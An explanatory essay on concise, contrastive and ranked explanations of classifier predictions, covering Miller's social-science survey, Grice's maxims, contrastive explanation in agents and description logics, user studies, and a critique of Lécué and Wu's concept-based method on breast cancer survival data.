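# Concise and ranked explanations of model predictions: measuring and reducing explanation size, and ordering concepts for users to choose from

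## What people ask of an explanation

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It takes a description of a case, such as a photograph, a patient record or a loan application, and returns a label, such as "teapot", "likely to survive five years" or "refuse". The label is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future. Most modern classifiers are built by machine learning, so nobody writes the rule that leads from description to label. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match those of a large set of examples well enough. The resulting classifier can be very accurate even when its makers can't say why it labeled a given photograph "teapot".

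The program receives the description as features, which are the individual input values. In a table of patients, a feature might be the patient's age or the year of an operation. In a photograph, a feature is the brightness of a single pixel, and a list of these values doesn't explain anything to a person. People reason in concepts, which are properties they can name, such as "has a spout". A concept may combine thousands of features, as "has a spout" does, or only two. For example, the concept "born 1925 to 1941" follows from the features "aged 35" and "operated on in 1963".

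A post hoc explanation gives reasons for a single prediction made by a finished classifier. A different approach is to build a classifier simple enough to read directly. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) also distinguishes explanation from justification, which argues that a decision is good and need not describe how the program reached it.

Suppose a model labels a photograph "teapot" and someone asks why it did not choose "vase". "It has a spout" is enough of an answer, without the lid, the glaze or the curve of the belly. This explanation has a size of one because it uses one concept. It is faithful only if it describes what the model actually did, and a spout may be plainly visible in the photograph but have had little to do with the label.

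### What the social sciences found

Miller complained that researchers who build explanation tools mostly rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. So he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. The survey appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, and many later papers take their idea of a human-friendly explanation from it.

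Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. Here, "teapot" is the fact and "vase" is the foil. People often don't state the foil, but the right answer depends on it. Pointing to the spout doesn't help someone who expected "watering can", because watering cans also have spouts.

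People also select which causes to include in an explanation. Miller cites the psychologist Denis Hilton, who mapped the causal chain in a story about a fatal car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People who explain such a crash name one or two causes. They tend to pick what was unusual, what someone did on purpose, what happened recently, and what differs between fact and foil. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people cite faulty seals, not the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, and the oxygen is the more certain cause, but it is present at every launch and so isn't unusual.

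The third finding is that explanations are social. The explainer passes knowledge to someone else and adapts the explanation to what that person already seems to know. The fourth, which later summaries often omit, is that causes satisfy people better than statistics do. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about 50%. Similarly, "most training images with similar pixels were teapots" does little to explain why a model labeled an image a teapot.

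Experiments support the idea that people prefer explanations with few causes. Miller describes a study by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which participants read about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. They preferred "she is pregnant" to a combination of three separate causes (she stopped exercising, she has mononucleosis, she has a stomach virus). They may have done so because one cause is more likely than three at once. Lombrozo tested this with a similar design, giving some participants figures that made the combination of separate causes more probable than the single one. The preference for the single cause weakened, and it weakened further when she stated the joint probability outright, but the combination still had to be much more probable before people chose it. Part of the preference therefore looks like a bias.

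### Explanation as conversation

The idea that explaining is a kind of conversation comes largely from a 1990 article by Hilton. In his account, the explainer first diagnoses why an event happened, then explains it to someone to close a gap in that person's knowledge. The same diagnosis can therefore lead to different explanations for different listeners.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, restates how people choose among causes. The explainer compares the case in which the event occurred with a case in which it did not, treats the factors common to both as background, and gives the factor that differs as "the" explanation. His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan. The state of war was a necessary condition, but it would also have been present if the United States had continued to fight by conventional means, so it does not explain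 why the United States chose the bomb instead. Similarly, people telling a teapot from a vase don't mention that both are hollow and open at the top.

For the telling, Hilton relied on the philosopher Paul Grice, who lectured at Harvard in 1967 on what makes conversation rational. Grice's cooperative principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives it, asks speakers to make their contribution "such as is required" by the accepted purpose of the exchange. Grice then set out more specific maxims in four categories. Two of these govern how much information to give. Quantity tells the speaker to be as informative as is required, and no more informative than that. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant". (Quality concerns truth and evidence. Manner concerns how the speaker puts things, and its maxims include "be brief", a warning against wordiness.)

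Grice's maxim of Quantity forbids saying too little as well as too much, though designers often read it as a call for brevity, which they judge by feel. How much is "required" depends on the purpose of the explanation. Miller's survey misquotes Grice's principle as "as much as is required", which makes amount look like the main concern. Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much. The blog post *logic and conversation* (2020) quotes a passage in which he suggests that the maxim of relevance may already achieve the same effect. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, argues that the words "as is required" depend on relevance. If that is right, Quantity sets no separate limit on how many reasons to give. The proper number depends on what is relevant to the listener, so the same two-concept answer can be too long for one person and too short for another.

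Irrelevant material in an explanation does harm beyond wasting the reader's time. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted a student's grade average after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received facts about him that had no bearing on grades, and they made less extreme predictions in both conditions. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told one group that the facts were picked at random from the student's history, and the effect disappeared. The participants had evidently assumed that nobody would mention a fact without a reason. Similarly, adding "and the photograph was taken indoors" to the explanation "it has a spout" may make the spout a less convincing reason for the prediction.

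### From findings to design requirements

Lécué and Wu (2018), in *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, turned this material into a specification for software. They took three observations from Miller: human explanation implies social interaction, users favour contrast, and users select the explanations they believe most relevant to themselves. From these they drew requirements for any algorithm that generates explanations:

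- The explanation must be concise, so the algorithm should optimise its size using a quantifiable measure.
- It must show contrastive information, with evidence from the other class as well as from the predicted one.
- It must rank its content, so that users can choose by relevance.

For the teapot, such a system would keep the list of concepts short, show concepts typical of vases alongside those typical of teapots, and rank them.

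This was a useful step because a programmer can optimise a number and a critic can check it, which they can't do with an instruction like "don't go on too long". But the derivation is less rigorous than it looks. Lécué and Wu base conciseness on the observations about social interaction and contrast, though the social observation, as they word it, requires meaningful vocabulary but not brevity. Contrast does favour short answers because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, an explanation need only cite what differs between fact and foil.

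In Miller's account, the listener cares about a small subset of the causes, and the explainer selects from that subset to give a single short answer. In Lécué and Wu's, the user chooses from a ranked list. Although the ranking is meant to serve the user's sense of relevance, its scores come from weights on training examples and distances in a graph of concepts, so everyone who asks about the same prediction gets the same order. Lécué and Wu left user profiles to future work.

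### From what people prefer to what a machine should do

The descriptive claim that people give few reasons and prefer to receive few is easily confused with the recommendation that a machine should select the few and leave out the rest. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a text on robots and other planning systems, turns the first into the second within a few lines. It reports from the social sciences that explanations "need to be" contrastive, social and selective, and it takes selective to mean that they include only relevant details and are in some sense minimal.

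The recommendation may be sound, but it depends on two assumptions that the observation does not support. The first is that what people prefer is good for them, yet Lombrozo's participants preferred explanations that were less likely to be true. The second is that the preference is general. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation and found that the contrastive ones, which were also short by design, were not the most preferred or the most understandable overall. The results depended on the person and the situation. Kulesza and colleagues, whose work on a song recommender Miller summarises, concluded that explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people, which are competing aims.

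A person explaining something to a friend has some idea what the friend expected, and can say more if the friend looks puzzled. A classifier with an explanation tool can do neither unless someone builds in the ability. The tool's designer selects what explanations will include in advance, by choosing a scoring rule.

A system's designer may judge explanations by a different standard from the people who receive them. Miller allows that if a system is meant to build trust, simplicity could matter as much as likelihood, or even more. He also allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the person who wants to understand. I doubt many loan applicants would choose to have their explanations judged this way.

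### Relevance to the model and relevance to the user

Everyone agrees that the selected reasons should be relevant, but "relevant" can mean two things. Relevance to the model is how much a concept contributes to the model's output, as measured by a stated scoring rule. For instance, one could blank out the spout and record how far the score for "teapot" falls. Relevance to the user is how much the concept matters to the person asking, given what they know and want.

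Sometimes the concept that contributed most to a prediction also answers the user's question, as the spout might when a model labels a photograph "teapot". But an engineer might suspect that the model has learned to associate saucers with teapots, because most teapots in the training photographs stood beside one. If the saucer contributed only a little to this prediction, a ranking by contribution would put it near the bottom, even though it is the only concept on the list that the engineer cares about.

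People adjust their explanations to the listener without much prompting. In one experiment from *Attribution in conversational context*, which Miller describes, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. All participants explained the same assault, but to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose unusual factors that they thought their partner had not heard about.

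Halpern and Pearl formally define explanation relative to what the listener knows. They represent the listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation rules out some of these until the listener can identify the cause. A fact the listener already takes for granted rules out nothing, even if it is a strong cause. To compute relevance to the listener, a machine needs a model of the user. Cawsey's EDGE, a dialogue system from the early 1990s, kept such a model and updated it by asking users what they knew. According to Miller, machine learning methods have mostly selected what to include in an explanation by how important each feature was to the decision. When a tool presents "the most relevant reasons", it is therefore safest to assume that these are the reasons most relevant to the model, unless its makers show otherwise.

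The shorter an explanation is, the more it matters what it includes, because the listener cannot tell whether something important was left out. Grice's account may explain why listeners overlook such omissions. A driver low on petrol who hears that there is a station around the corner concludes that it is open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. Someone who hears "it has a spout" may likewise conclude that nothing else counted. If the saucer counted too, that conclusion is false, even though the explanation was true. A longer list would have prevented the mistake, but it might have weakened the emphasis on the spout.

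This matters less with a teapot than in an invented case that Ahn and colleagues describe. Jane, a retired woman of sixty-seven, applies for a loan to renovate her home, and the bank turns her down. The explanation from the bank's system lists her credit score and financial history. Jane wants to know whether her age or her retirement had anything to do with it. A two-item list ordered by contribution will omit age whether it contributed slightly or not at all.

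## Why a contrastive question gets a shorter answer

Jane could have asked the bank the narrower question of why it refused her a loan when it gave one to her neighbour. If both own their homes and live on modest pensions, the answer should leave those facts out. It should include the two payments Jane missed last year if her neighbour missed none.

The philosopher Peter Lipton stated this principle in 1990 and 1991 as the difference condition. As *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) restates it, to explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's failure to happen. Jane's pension and her neighbour's pension are separate facts, but they correspond because they play the same part in both cases, so the explanation omits them.

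### What drops out

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, gives an example with few enough causes to list. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a design in which a program picks its actions from a tree of goals, each with conditions attached. The agent in the example has to get coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card (its own or a colleague's), to Ann's office, which requires Ann to be there, or to a shop, which requires money. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you take your own card?" has six parts:

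- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
- It had its own card.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.

Now suppose the question is why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's. The first four items are true whichever card it takes, so the answer can omit them. The answer is then that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

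The saving depends on the foil. Someone might instead ask why the agent took its card rather than setting off for the shop. These two courses of action separate at the top of the tree and share only the general goal of getting coffee, which was not on the list to begin with. Winikoff does not work through this case, but applying his rules to it gives all six items again. (His rules are looser here than Lipton's condition, since Ann's absence has no bearing on the choice between kitchen and shop. A strict reading would drop it but keep most of the list.)

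When the user names no foil, Winikoff has the program consider every action it could have taken instead, answer for each one, and merge the answers. The merged answer omits a cause only if it is irrelevant to every foil. In the coffee example, every cause is relevant to the shop foil, so the merged answer is no shorter than the full list. A designer who wants short answers therefore has a good reason to ask users what they expected.

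To measure how much shorter contrastive answers typically are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared the full answer with the contrastive one for each action and each possible foil. Once the full answer had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer grew. Part of the reduction comes from an extra assumption, which Winikoff bases on Grice, that a person who asks about one action found the earlier ones unsurprising. The answer can therefore leave out whatever made those earlier actions possible.

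### Alice, Bob and the formal version

A program can subtract shared causes only if it has a list of causes and a way to tell which ones correspond. Both are available in a knowledge base, which consists of general rules and statements about individuals. A program called a reasoner draws logical conclusions from these rules and statements. Description logics are a family of formal languages for writing such rules. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) defines a contrastive problem as a knowledge base, a concept, a fact individual who provably falls under the concept, and a foil individual who does not.

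In their example, the concept is "gets an interview". The rules give an interview to anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. Anyone who leads a research group or has funding is qualified, but postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice has published in the journal AIJ, leads a group called KR and has NSF funding. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. It follows that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

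One could explain the two outcomes separately. Alice got an interview because she published in a journal and leads a group. Bob would have got one if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. Both explanations are correct, but they are hard to compare, because Alice's relies on leading a group and Bob's relies on funding. Koopmann and colleagues avoid this by writing a single pattern with blanks and filling it in twice:

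| Pattern | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The person published at a venue | AIJ | AAAI |
| The venue is a journal | Yes | Missing |
| The person has funding from someone | NSF | Missing |

The pattern has to meet several conditions. Filled in for either person, it must be enough, together with the rules, to produce an interview. Everything in it must be true of Alice, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. The first row is true of both people and forms the commonality. The other two are the difference, and they give the answer: Alice's publication is in a journal and Bob's is not, and only Alice has funding. (For a classifier, the nearest counterpart to what Bob lacks is a minimal change set, a set of features whose change can alter the prediction, with no feature to spare.)

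Readers may need the commonality even though it is not part of the difference. Mahmood and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company hires Alice, who publishes in machine learning, as an AI expert, but does not hire Bob, who publishes in mathematics. A literal translation of Lipton's condition can produce the answer that mathematics is not a field of AI, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know that Bob publishes in mathematics. The translation omits that fact because it is true, and so is not missing from Bob's case. Mahmood and colleagues therefore list the true statements in the foil's case separately from the missing ones.

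They also prove that contrast can make an answer much shorter. In their construction, an individual reaches a conclusion through a series of stages, with two ways to pass each stage. With ten stages, there are 1,024 different explanations of why the individual reached the end, each containing 21 statements. Suppose the foil is an individual who lacks the property needed to start. The same rules apply to both individuals, so the contrastive explanation omits them. The smallest one has two statements, that the first individual has the starting property and that the foil lacks it.

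The savings were much smaller when Koopmann and colleagues ran a prototype on 81 existing knowledge bases in two collections. The difference between fact and foil averaged 1.42 statements in one collection and 1.29 in the other. The commonality, which a contrastive answer can leave out, averaged only 0.45 and 0.34. By these averages, contrast removed between a fifth and a quarter of the statements about individuals. People usually ask why Alice and not Bob when the two seem similar, but the program chose its questions at random and required only that the two individuals share one concept, so the test may understate the savings.

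### Choosing among differences

Alice and Bob differ in many ways, so a program needs a rule for choosing which difference to report. Koopmann and colleagues call an answer difference-minimal if no other answer's difference is a proper part of its difference. Under a stricter version, the difference must contain the fewest statements possible.

On its own, this rule favors an empty answer. "Alice got an interview and Bob didn't" satisfies the definition with a difference of one statement, but it explains nothing. One remedy is to allow only statements that appear explicitly in the data, although this can make a good answer longer. In another example from the paper, anyone who is qualified and has a nomination gets a job offer, and every professor is qualified. The data list Alice as a professor with a nomination and Bob only as qualified. Using only explicit statements, the difference is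 that Alice is a professor and has a nomination. If the program can also use what the rules imply, it can count "qualified" as common to both, which leaves the nomination as the only difference. This answer is shorter and more accurate, since Bob did not need to be a professor.

Some answers describe a situation that contradicts the knowledge base. If funding no longer made anyone qualified, Bob would have to lead a group to get an interview, which he can't do as a postdoc. Koopmann and colleagues still allow the answer "he would have needed a journal publication and a group to lead", but they attach a conflict set, which is a minimal set of existing statements that must be withdrawn to make the situation consistent. Here it contains only "Bob is a postdoc". An answer is conflict-minimal if no other answer's conflict set is a proper subset of its own.

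Avoiding conflicts rules out far-fetched answers, but it can make answers much longer. In one of the paper's examples, put in everyday terms, a person is eligible if they trust someone who trusts a doctor. Alice is a doctor and trusts herself, so she is eligible. Bob is not a doctor and trusts no doctors. The simplest way to make Bob eligible would be for him to trust Alice, but this contradicts the knowledge base because she is a doctor. To avoid the conflict, the answer has to include an invented third person whom Bob trusts and who trusts Alice.

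More complicated rules can require an answer to include many such invented individuals, because an individual that fits one role may break the rules in another. The number can grow exponentially, and Koopmann and colleagues prove that for some families of problems every conflict-minimal answer is exponentially larger than the problem itself. A program that allows conflicts and minimizes the difference instead can find an answer in a polynomial number of steps, if it has a reasoner to check what follows from what. Finding the difference with the fewest statements is harder. Conflicts were rare in the prototype's answers, so the worst case may not come up often in practice.

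Even if two explanations have the same size, one can be much easier to follow. Mahmood and colleagues give an abstract example, which I'll fill in with names. Anyone with a degree and a licence is eligible, and anyone eligible goes on a shortlist. Carol has a degree and a licence, and the knowledge base contains nothing about Dan. Here are two explanations of why Carol is on the shortlist and Dan is not:

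- Carol has a degree. Carol has a licence. A degree and a licence make a person eligible. Dan's eligibility is missing.
- Carol has a degree. Carol has a licence. Dan's degree is missing. Dan's licence is missing.

Both explanations have four statements, none of them unnecessary. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish them by divergence, the number of statements on either side that have no counterpart on the other after swapping the names. The eligibility explanation has a divergence of four, and the degree-and-licence explanation has zero. They prefer lower divergence because it lets the reader compare Carol and Dan item by item.

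Minimizing divergence has its own problem, because it can select a much longer explanation. In another example from Mahmood and colleagues, Dan definitely has no degree, but there is a second route to eligibility with ten conditions, all of which Carol meets. An explanation that covers the ten conditions for both people has twenty statements and a divergence of zero. The explanation that mentions Dan's missing eligibility still has four statements and a divergence of four, so minimizing divergence selects the longer one. Mahmood and colleagues consider the longer one the easier comparison, but they did not test it on readers, and I suspect many people would prefer the shorter one.

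### Contrast in experiments with people

A contrastive answer is short partly because the reader supplies the rest. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether the shorter answer is worth this extra work for the reader. Participants saw a maze and a decision tree, a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions that explained a software agent's strategy, and had to predict which way the agent would move. In the complete version of the tree, every branch ended in a move, while in the contrastive version, some branches ended in an instruction to do the same as a strategy participants had memorized beforehand. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten, and each participant saw both kinds of explanation in all four combinations of size.

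| Size of the two trees | Response time | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete was easier |
| Both large | Complete was faster | No significant difference |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete was faster | Complete was easier |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size, and accuracy did not differ significantly either. When asked, 98% of participants could recall the familiar strategy, so forgetting it was probably not the problem. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping it in mind took effort, which would mean that the contrastive tree saved space on the screen but made more work for the reader. The results come from 51 people, after the researchers excluded 36 others who failed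 the practice questions. Participants had also just learned the familiar strategy for the experiment, whereas someone who asks "why not the other one?" already has the other one in mind.

The same paper cites an earlier study by Amitai and Amir in which contrast did help. Participants had to choose the better of two agents, and they chose more successfully with an explanation contrasting the agents than with two complete summaries. Because the task was itself a comparison, the contrastive explanation gave participants differences they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

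Winikoff tested explanations of single actions, where a contrastive question comes more naturally. His 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, while median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people who received contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly, and in one they felt they understood it better. Winikoff reports no correction for multiple tests on these comparisons, and several results only just reached significance, so some may be due to chance.

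All three groups also saw both kinds of explanation side by side and said which they preferred. They favoured the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no significant difference in the others. Winikoff suggests a plausible reason why they preferred the full one in one of those scenarios. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by tossing. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which a person would want to know if they were wondering why the robot flipped it at all.

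Contrastive explanations may have done better than full ones in this study partly because they were shorter. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. Contrastive explanations did not significantly increase trust or confidence compared with no explanation. The study did not include a short explanation without a foil, which would have helped separate the effect of contrast from the effect of length.

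Adding a foil makes an explanation longer when the non-contrastive version is already short. In *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues showed 80 people three recommended recipes with three explanations each. The non-contrastive explanations picked out a few important features of the recipe or of what users had accepted before. The contrastive ones described where a second, similar recipe was worse. Participants rated the contrastive explanations lower overall than either non-contrastive kind (p = 0.02 for each comparison), and in a questionnaire they found the contrastive sample harder to understand. The difference was significant for only one of the three recommendation methods when Buzcu and colleagues analyzed them separately. The system had chosen the second recipe without anyone asking about it. A foil of this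 kind gives the reader more to process without removing much from the explanation.

Ahn and colleagues compared six explanation styles by having each of 698 participants read one of six scenarios and rank the styles. The complete style, which listed all the causes, came first overall on every measure of value, even though participants found it harder to tell important from unimportant information in it than in most of the shorter ones.

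Contrastive explanations did better when something had gone wrong. For a late arrival, a comparison with an earlier on-time journey rated about as well as the complete explanation. For a diagnosis of heart risk, so did a comparison with a healthier user. This was clearest for the loan refusal, where the most popular styles were a counterfactual, which told the applicant what would have changed the decision, and a comparison with an applicant who got the loan. These are preferences about written scenarios, so they don't show whether people understood the decisions better.

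The participants also disagreed about which foil they wanted. Of the 77 who mentioned comparisons in their written comments, some liked seeing how they differed from people with the opposite outcome, and others wanted no comparison at all. Fourteen objected specifically to comparisons with other people. On average, those fourteen ranked counterfactual explanations first, where the foil is the applicant's own case with different details.

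## A complete method: from training examples to ranked concepts

A program can explain why Alice got an interview and Bob didn't if someone has written down the rules for interviews. A classifier trained on examples comes with no such rules, so Lécué and Wu, who wanted concise, contrastive and ranked explanations, built their method on the training examples. It selects examples from both classes, describes them using concepts, searches for a few general concepts that cover the examples, removes what the classes share, and ranks what remains.

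The running example uses the records of 306 patients from a 1958–1970 study of breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital. Each record has three features: the patient's age, the year of the operation, and the number of positive axillary nodes (lymph nodes in the armpit that contain cancer cells). The classifier predicts whether a patient survived for at least five years. The prediction to be explained is that a 30-year-old patient who had the operation in 1964 and had one positive node survived.

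### Choosing the examples

Lécué and Wu describe their method for two types of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The sign of the total decides the class. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k training cases most similar to the new one and predicts the class most of them belong to. Both have a decision boundary, where the prediction flips from one class to the other.

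The method picks training cases close to the patient, for local context, and training cases on or near the decision boundary, for the extremes. It does this for both the predicted class and the other class, so the explanation is contrastive from the start. If there are more than two classes, Lécué and Wu suggest contrasting the prediction with only the next one or two most probable labels. The classifier's probabilities then determine the foil, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

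With logistic regression, finding cases near the boundary only requires measuring distances. With nearest neighbours, Lécué and Wu use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In the example, 42 patients lie on the hull of the training data. To reduce this number, the method picks evenly spaced values of the feature that varies most (here, age) and samples patients on the hull close to each value. With up to eight patients at each of four ages, at most 32 records represent the whole training set.

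The hull is a poor substitute for the decision boundary because it follows the outer edge of the data, while a nearest-neighbours prediction changes wherever the vote is nearly tied, which can happen in the middle. For example, the oldest patient in the study is on the hull even if everyone of a similar age had the same outcome. The hull also takes longer to compute as features are added. With three features, the time grows slightly faster than the number of cases, but with 22 features, the worst-case time grows with the eleventh power of the number of cases. Lécué and Wu recommend an approximate hull for such data.

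Each boundary case then gets a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is its distance from the patient in question. For example, patient 16 in the data was 35, had the operation in 1963 and had no cancerous nodes. This patient differs from the one in question by five years of age, one calendar year and one node, so the distance is about 5.2 and the weight is about 0.16. This calculation uses the raw numbers, so five years of age count as much as five cancerous nodes. A designer would probably want to rescale the features first.

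### Turning values into concepts

Explanation tools often explain predictions only in terms of features. In *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021) complain that two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, score each raw feature's contribution and produce results that even an expert may not understand without extensive knowledge of the domain. Lécué and Wu try to avoid this by translating feature values into concepts, a step they call semantic uplift.

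To translate each feature value into a concept, a program first looks for a category in a large general-purpose knowledge graph such as DBpedia, which holds facts drawn from Wikipedia. It then looks for a matching concept in an ontology, a graph of the field's concepts linked mostly by the relation "is a kind of". The match depends on how similar the names and meanings are. Lécué and Wu use the larger graph first because a direct search of the ontology might find nothing.

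After uplift, patient 16 becomes "Silent Generation, operation in the 1960s, no positive axillary node". The most prominent concept in this example, the Silent Generation, covers people born from 1925 to 1941. Placing a patient in it requires both the age and the year of the operation, because the age and the dates of the study only narrow the birth year to between 1923 and 1935. The formula for uplift handles one feature at a time, so it leaves out the step that combines the two.

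The concept's usefulness is also debatable. Anyone from the Silent Generation who had surgery during the study was between 17 and 45 years old, so "Silent Generation" is a roundabout way to say that the patient was fairly young. A doctor would find "aged 30" clearer. People may not use a concept for a given task even if they can name it.

If a value has no matching concept in the ontology, the method stores it separately and leaves it out of the next step, so a feature can strongly affect the prediction and still be missing from the explanation. The method also assumes that at least some features are meaningful on their own. This holds for hospital records but not for the pixels in an image of a teapot, where another program would first have to detect the spout.

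### Searching for a few general concepts

The concepts from different patients go into one pool, and a concept's weight rises each time it appears. The pool may be large and its concepts too specific, so the method looks for more general concepts that cover several of them. If some patients were nurses and others surgeons, "hospital worker" might replace both. Lécué and Wu set three aims for this search: use few concepts, match as many of the input concepts as possible, and make the total weight of the matches as large as possible. They combine these into one score:

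a₁·s_v + a₂·s_l + a₃·s_d

The a's are constants that set the importance of each term, and Lécué and Wu give no values for them. The terms are:

- s_v = 1/(number of input concepts matched)
- s_l = 1/(number of concepts in the answer)
- s_d = the sum, over all matches, of the general concept's weight divided by the number of steps to it in the ontology

A general concept's weight is the sum of the weights of the concepts it covers, each multiplied by the strength of its link to the general concept.

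Checking every possible subset of concepts would take too long, so the algorithm samples. It first removes duplicates, sorts the concepts by weight and drops some that the ontology links to others in the pool. Then it repeats the following steps h times:

1. Take a random subset of the remaining concepts.
2. Find every concept that is one step away from at least two members of the subset.
3. Keep the mp concepts with the highest weights, where mp is a number the designer chooses.
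4. Treat these as the new subset and go up another level, stopping after k levels or when there is nothing left to find.
5. Compute the score, and keep the answer if it beats the best one so far.

Lécué and Wu call this random hill climbing, although ordinary hill climbing makes a move only if it improves the score. Here the program goes up a level whenever it can, and uses the score only to compare answers. Since the starting subsets are random, two runs can give different reasons for the same prediction unless the designer fixes the random seed.

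A more basic problem with the score is that s_v works against one of the aims. Matching two input concepts gives an s_v of 1/2, while matching ten gives 1/10, so if a₁ is positive, this term favors answers that match fewer input concepts. A negative a₁ would correct this, but Lécué and Wu don't mention one.

The size term, s_l, is higher for shorter lists, but the penalty for each added concept shrinks quickly. Adding a second concept lowers the term by 1/2, while adding a sixth lowers it by only 1/30. The total reduction is always less than 1, but the matching term has no upper limit, so a long list that matches many inputs can easily outscore a short one.

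Raising a₂ doesn't fully solve this. Suppose each concept in the answer covers two input concepts of its own, each with a weight of 0.16 (the figure for patient 16) and one step away along a link of strength 1. The general concept then has a weight of 0.32, which the score counts once for each match, so it adds 0.64. With a₂ set to 5, a₃ set to 1 and s_v left out, the scores are:

| Concepts in the answer | Size term | Matching term | Total |
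|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.64 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.28 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 4.20 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5.12 | 5.75 |

A list of three concepts, which many people would consider a sensible length, gets the lowest score in the table. The best answer has either one concept or as many as possible. Real data would be less regular, because the first few concepts usually match more than later ones, so medium-sized lists would score relatively better. A fixed penalty for each extra concept would behave more predictably than a reciprocal.

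In practice, mp does more than s_l to keep explanations short. Once the algorithm has gone up a level, the answer can contain at most mp concepts, a limit the designer sets in advance. The score only affects which answer within that limit is chosen.

In the cancer example, the search produces three concepts for the survivors:

- Silent Generation, with a weight of 0.9
- Operation in the 1960s, with a weight of 0.7
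- No positive axillary node, with a weight of 0.5

These are the same three concepts that described patient 16 before the search, so the example doesn't show the search generalizing anything. The formula also can't score such an answer. If each concept counts as a match for itself, the distance is zero and s_d divides by zero. If it doesn't, there are no matches and s_v divides by zero.

### Subtracting the contrast class

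The method runs the same search on the patients in the other class. It then uses concept difference, an operation from description logic, to remove from the survivors' concepts whatever the other class's concepts cover. In Lécué and Wu's example, the predicted class has the concept "graduate student" and the contrast class has "PhD student". The useful answer is then "graduate student but not PhD student", which in an ordinary ontology means "master's student".

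The difference contains every concept that is a kind of graduate student but not a kind of PhD student. It includes "master's student" and also "graduate student" itself, because every concept counts as a kind of itself. To choose among these concepts, the method scores their importance. Lécué and Wu intend the score to show how closely a concept is related to the concepts found in the data. They compute it by multiplying the weight of each concept in the predicted class's group by that concept's distance from the one being scored, then averaging the results.

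But multiplying by distance gives more distant concepts higher scores. If "graduate student" has a weight of 1, it scores 0, because its distance from itself is zero. "Master's student" is one step away and scores 1, and "first-year master's student" is two steps away and scores 2. The formula removes the unwanted "graduate student", but it also ranks the over-specific answer above the right one. Dividing by one plus the distance, as the method already does when it weights training cases, would match the stated intention. "Graduate student" would then come first, so the method would need a separate rule to remove it.

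In the cancer example, the contrast group contains "G.I. Generation" (the generation before the Silent Generation), "operation in the 1960s", "operation in the 1950s" and "no positive axillary node". Two of the survivors' three concepts are also on this list, so the method removes them and leaves only "Silent Generation". Its printed importance is 0.85, which the formula can't produce from the printed weights. "Silent Generation" is at distance zero from itself, so the score must come from the other two concepts, and no whole-number distances to them give an average of 0.85. Under the repaired formula, the score could be at most 0.5.

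Lécué and Wu describe the subtraction as keeping concepts that don't fall under any of the contrast concepts, and the example follows this description. Their formula is looser because it subtracts each contrast concept separately and keeps every concept that remains after at least one subtraction. An operation in the 1960s isn't a kind of G.I. Generation, so subtracting "G.I. Generation" doesn't remove "operation in the 1960s". The formula would therefore put it back into the answer, unless its importance fell below a threshold that the designer sets.

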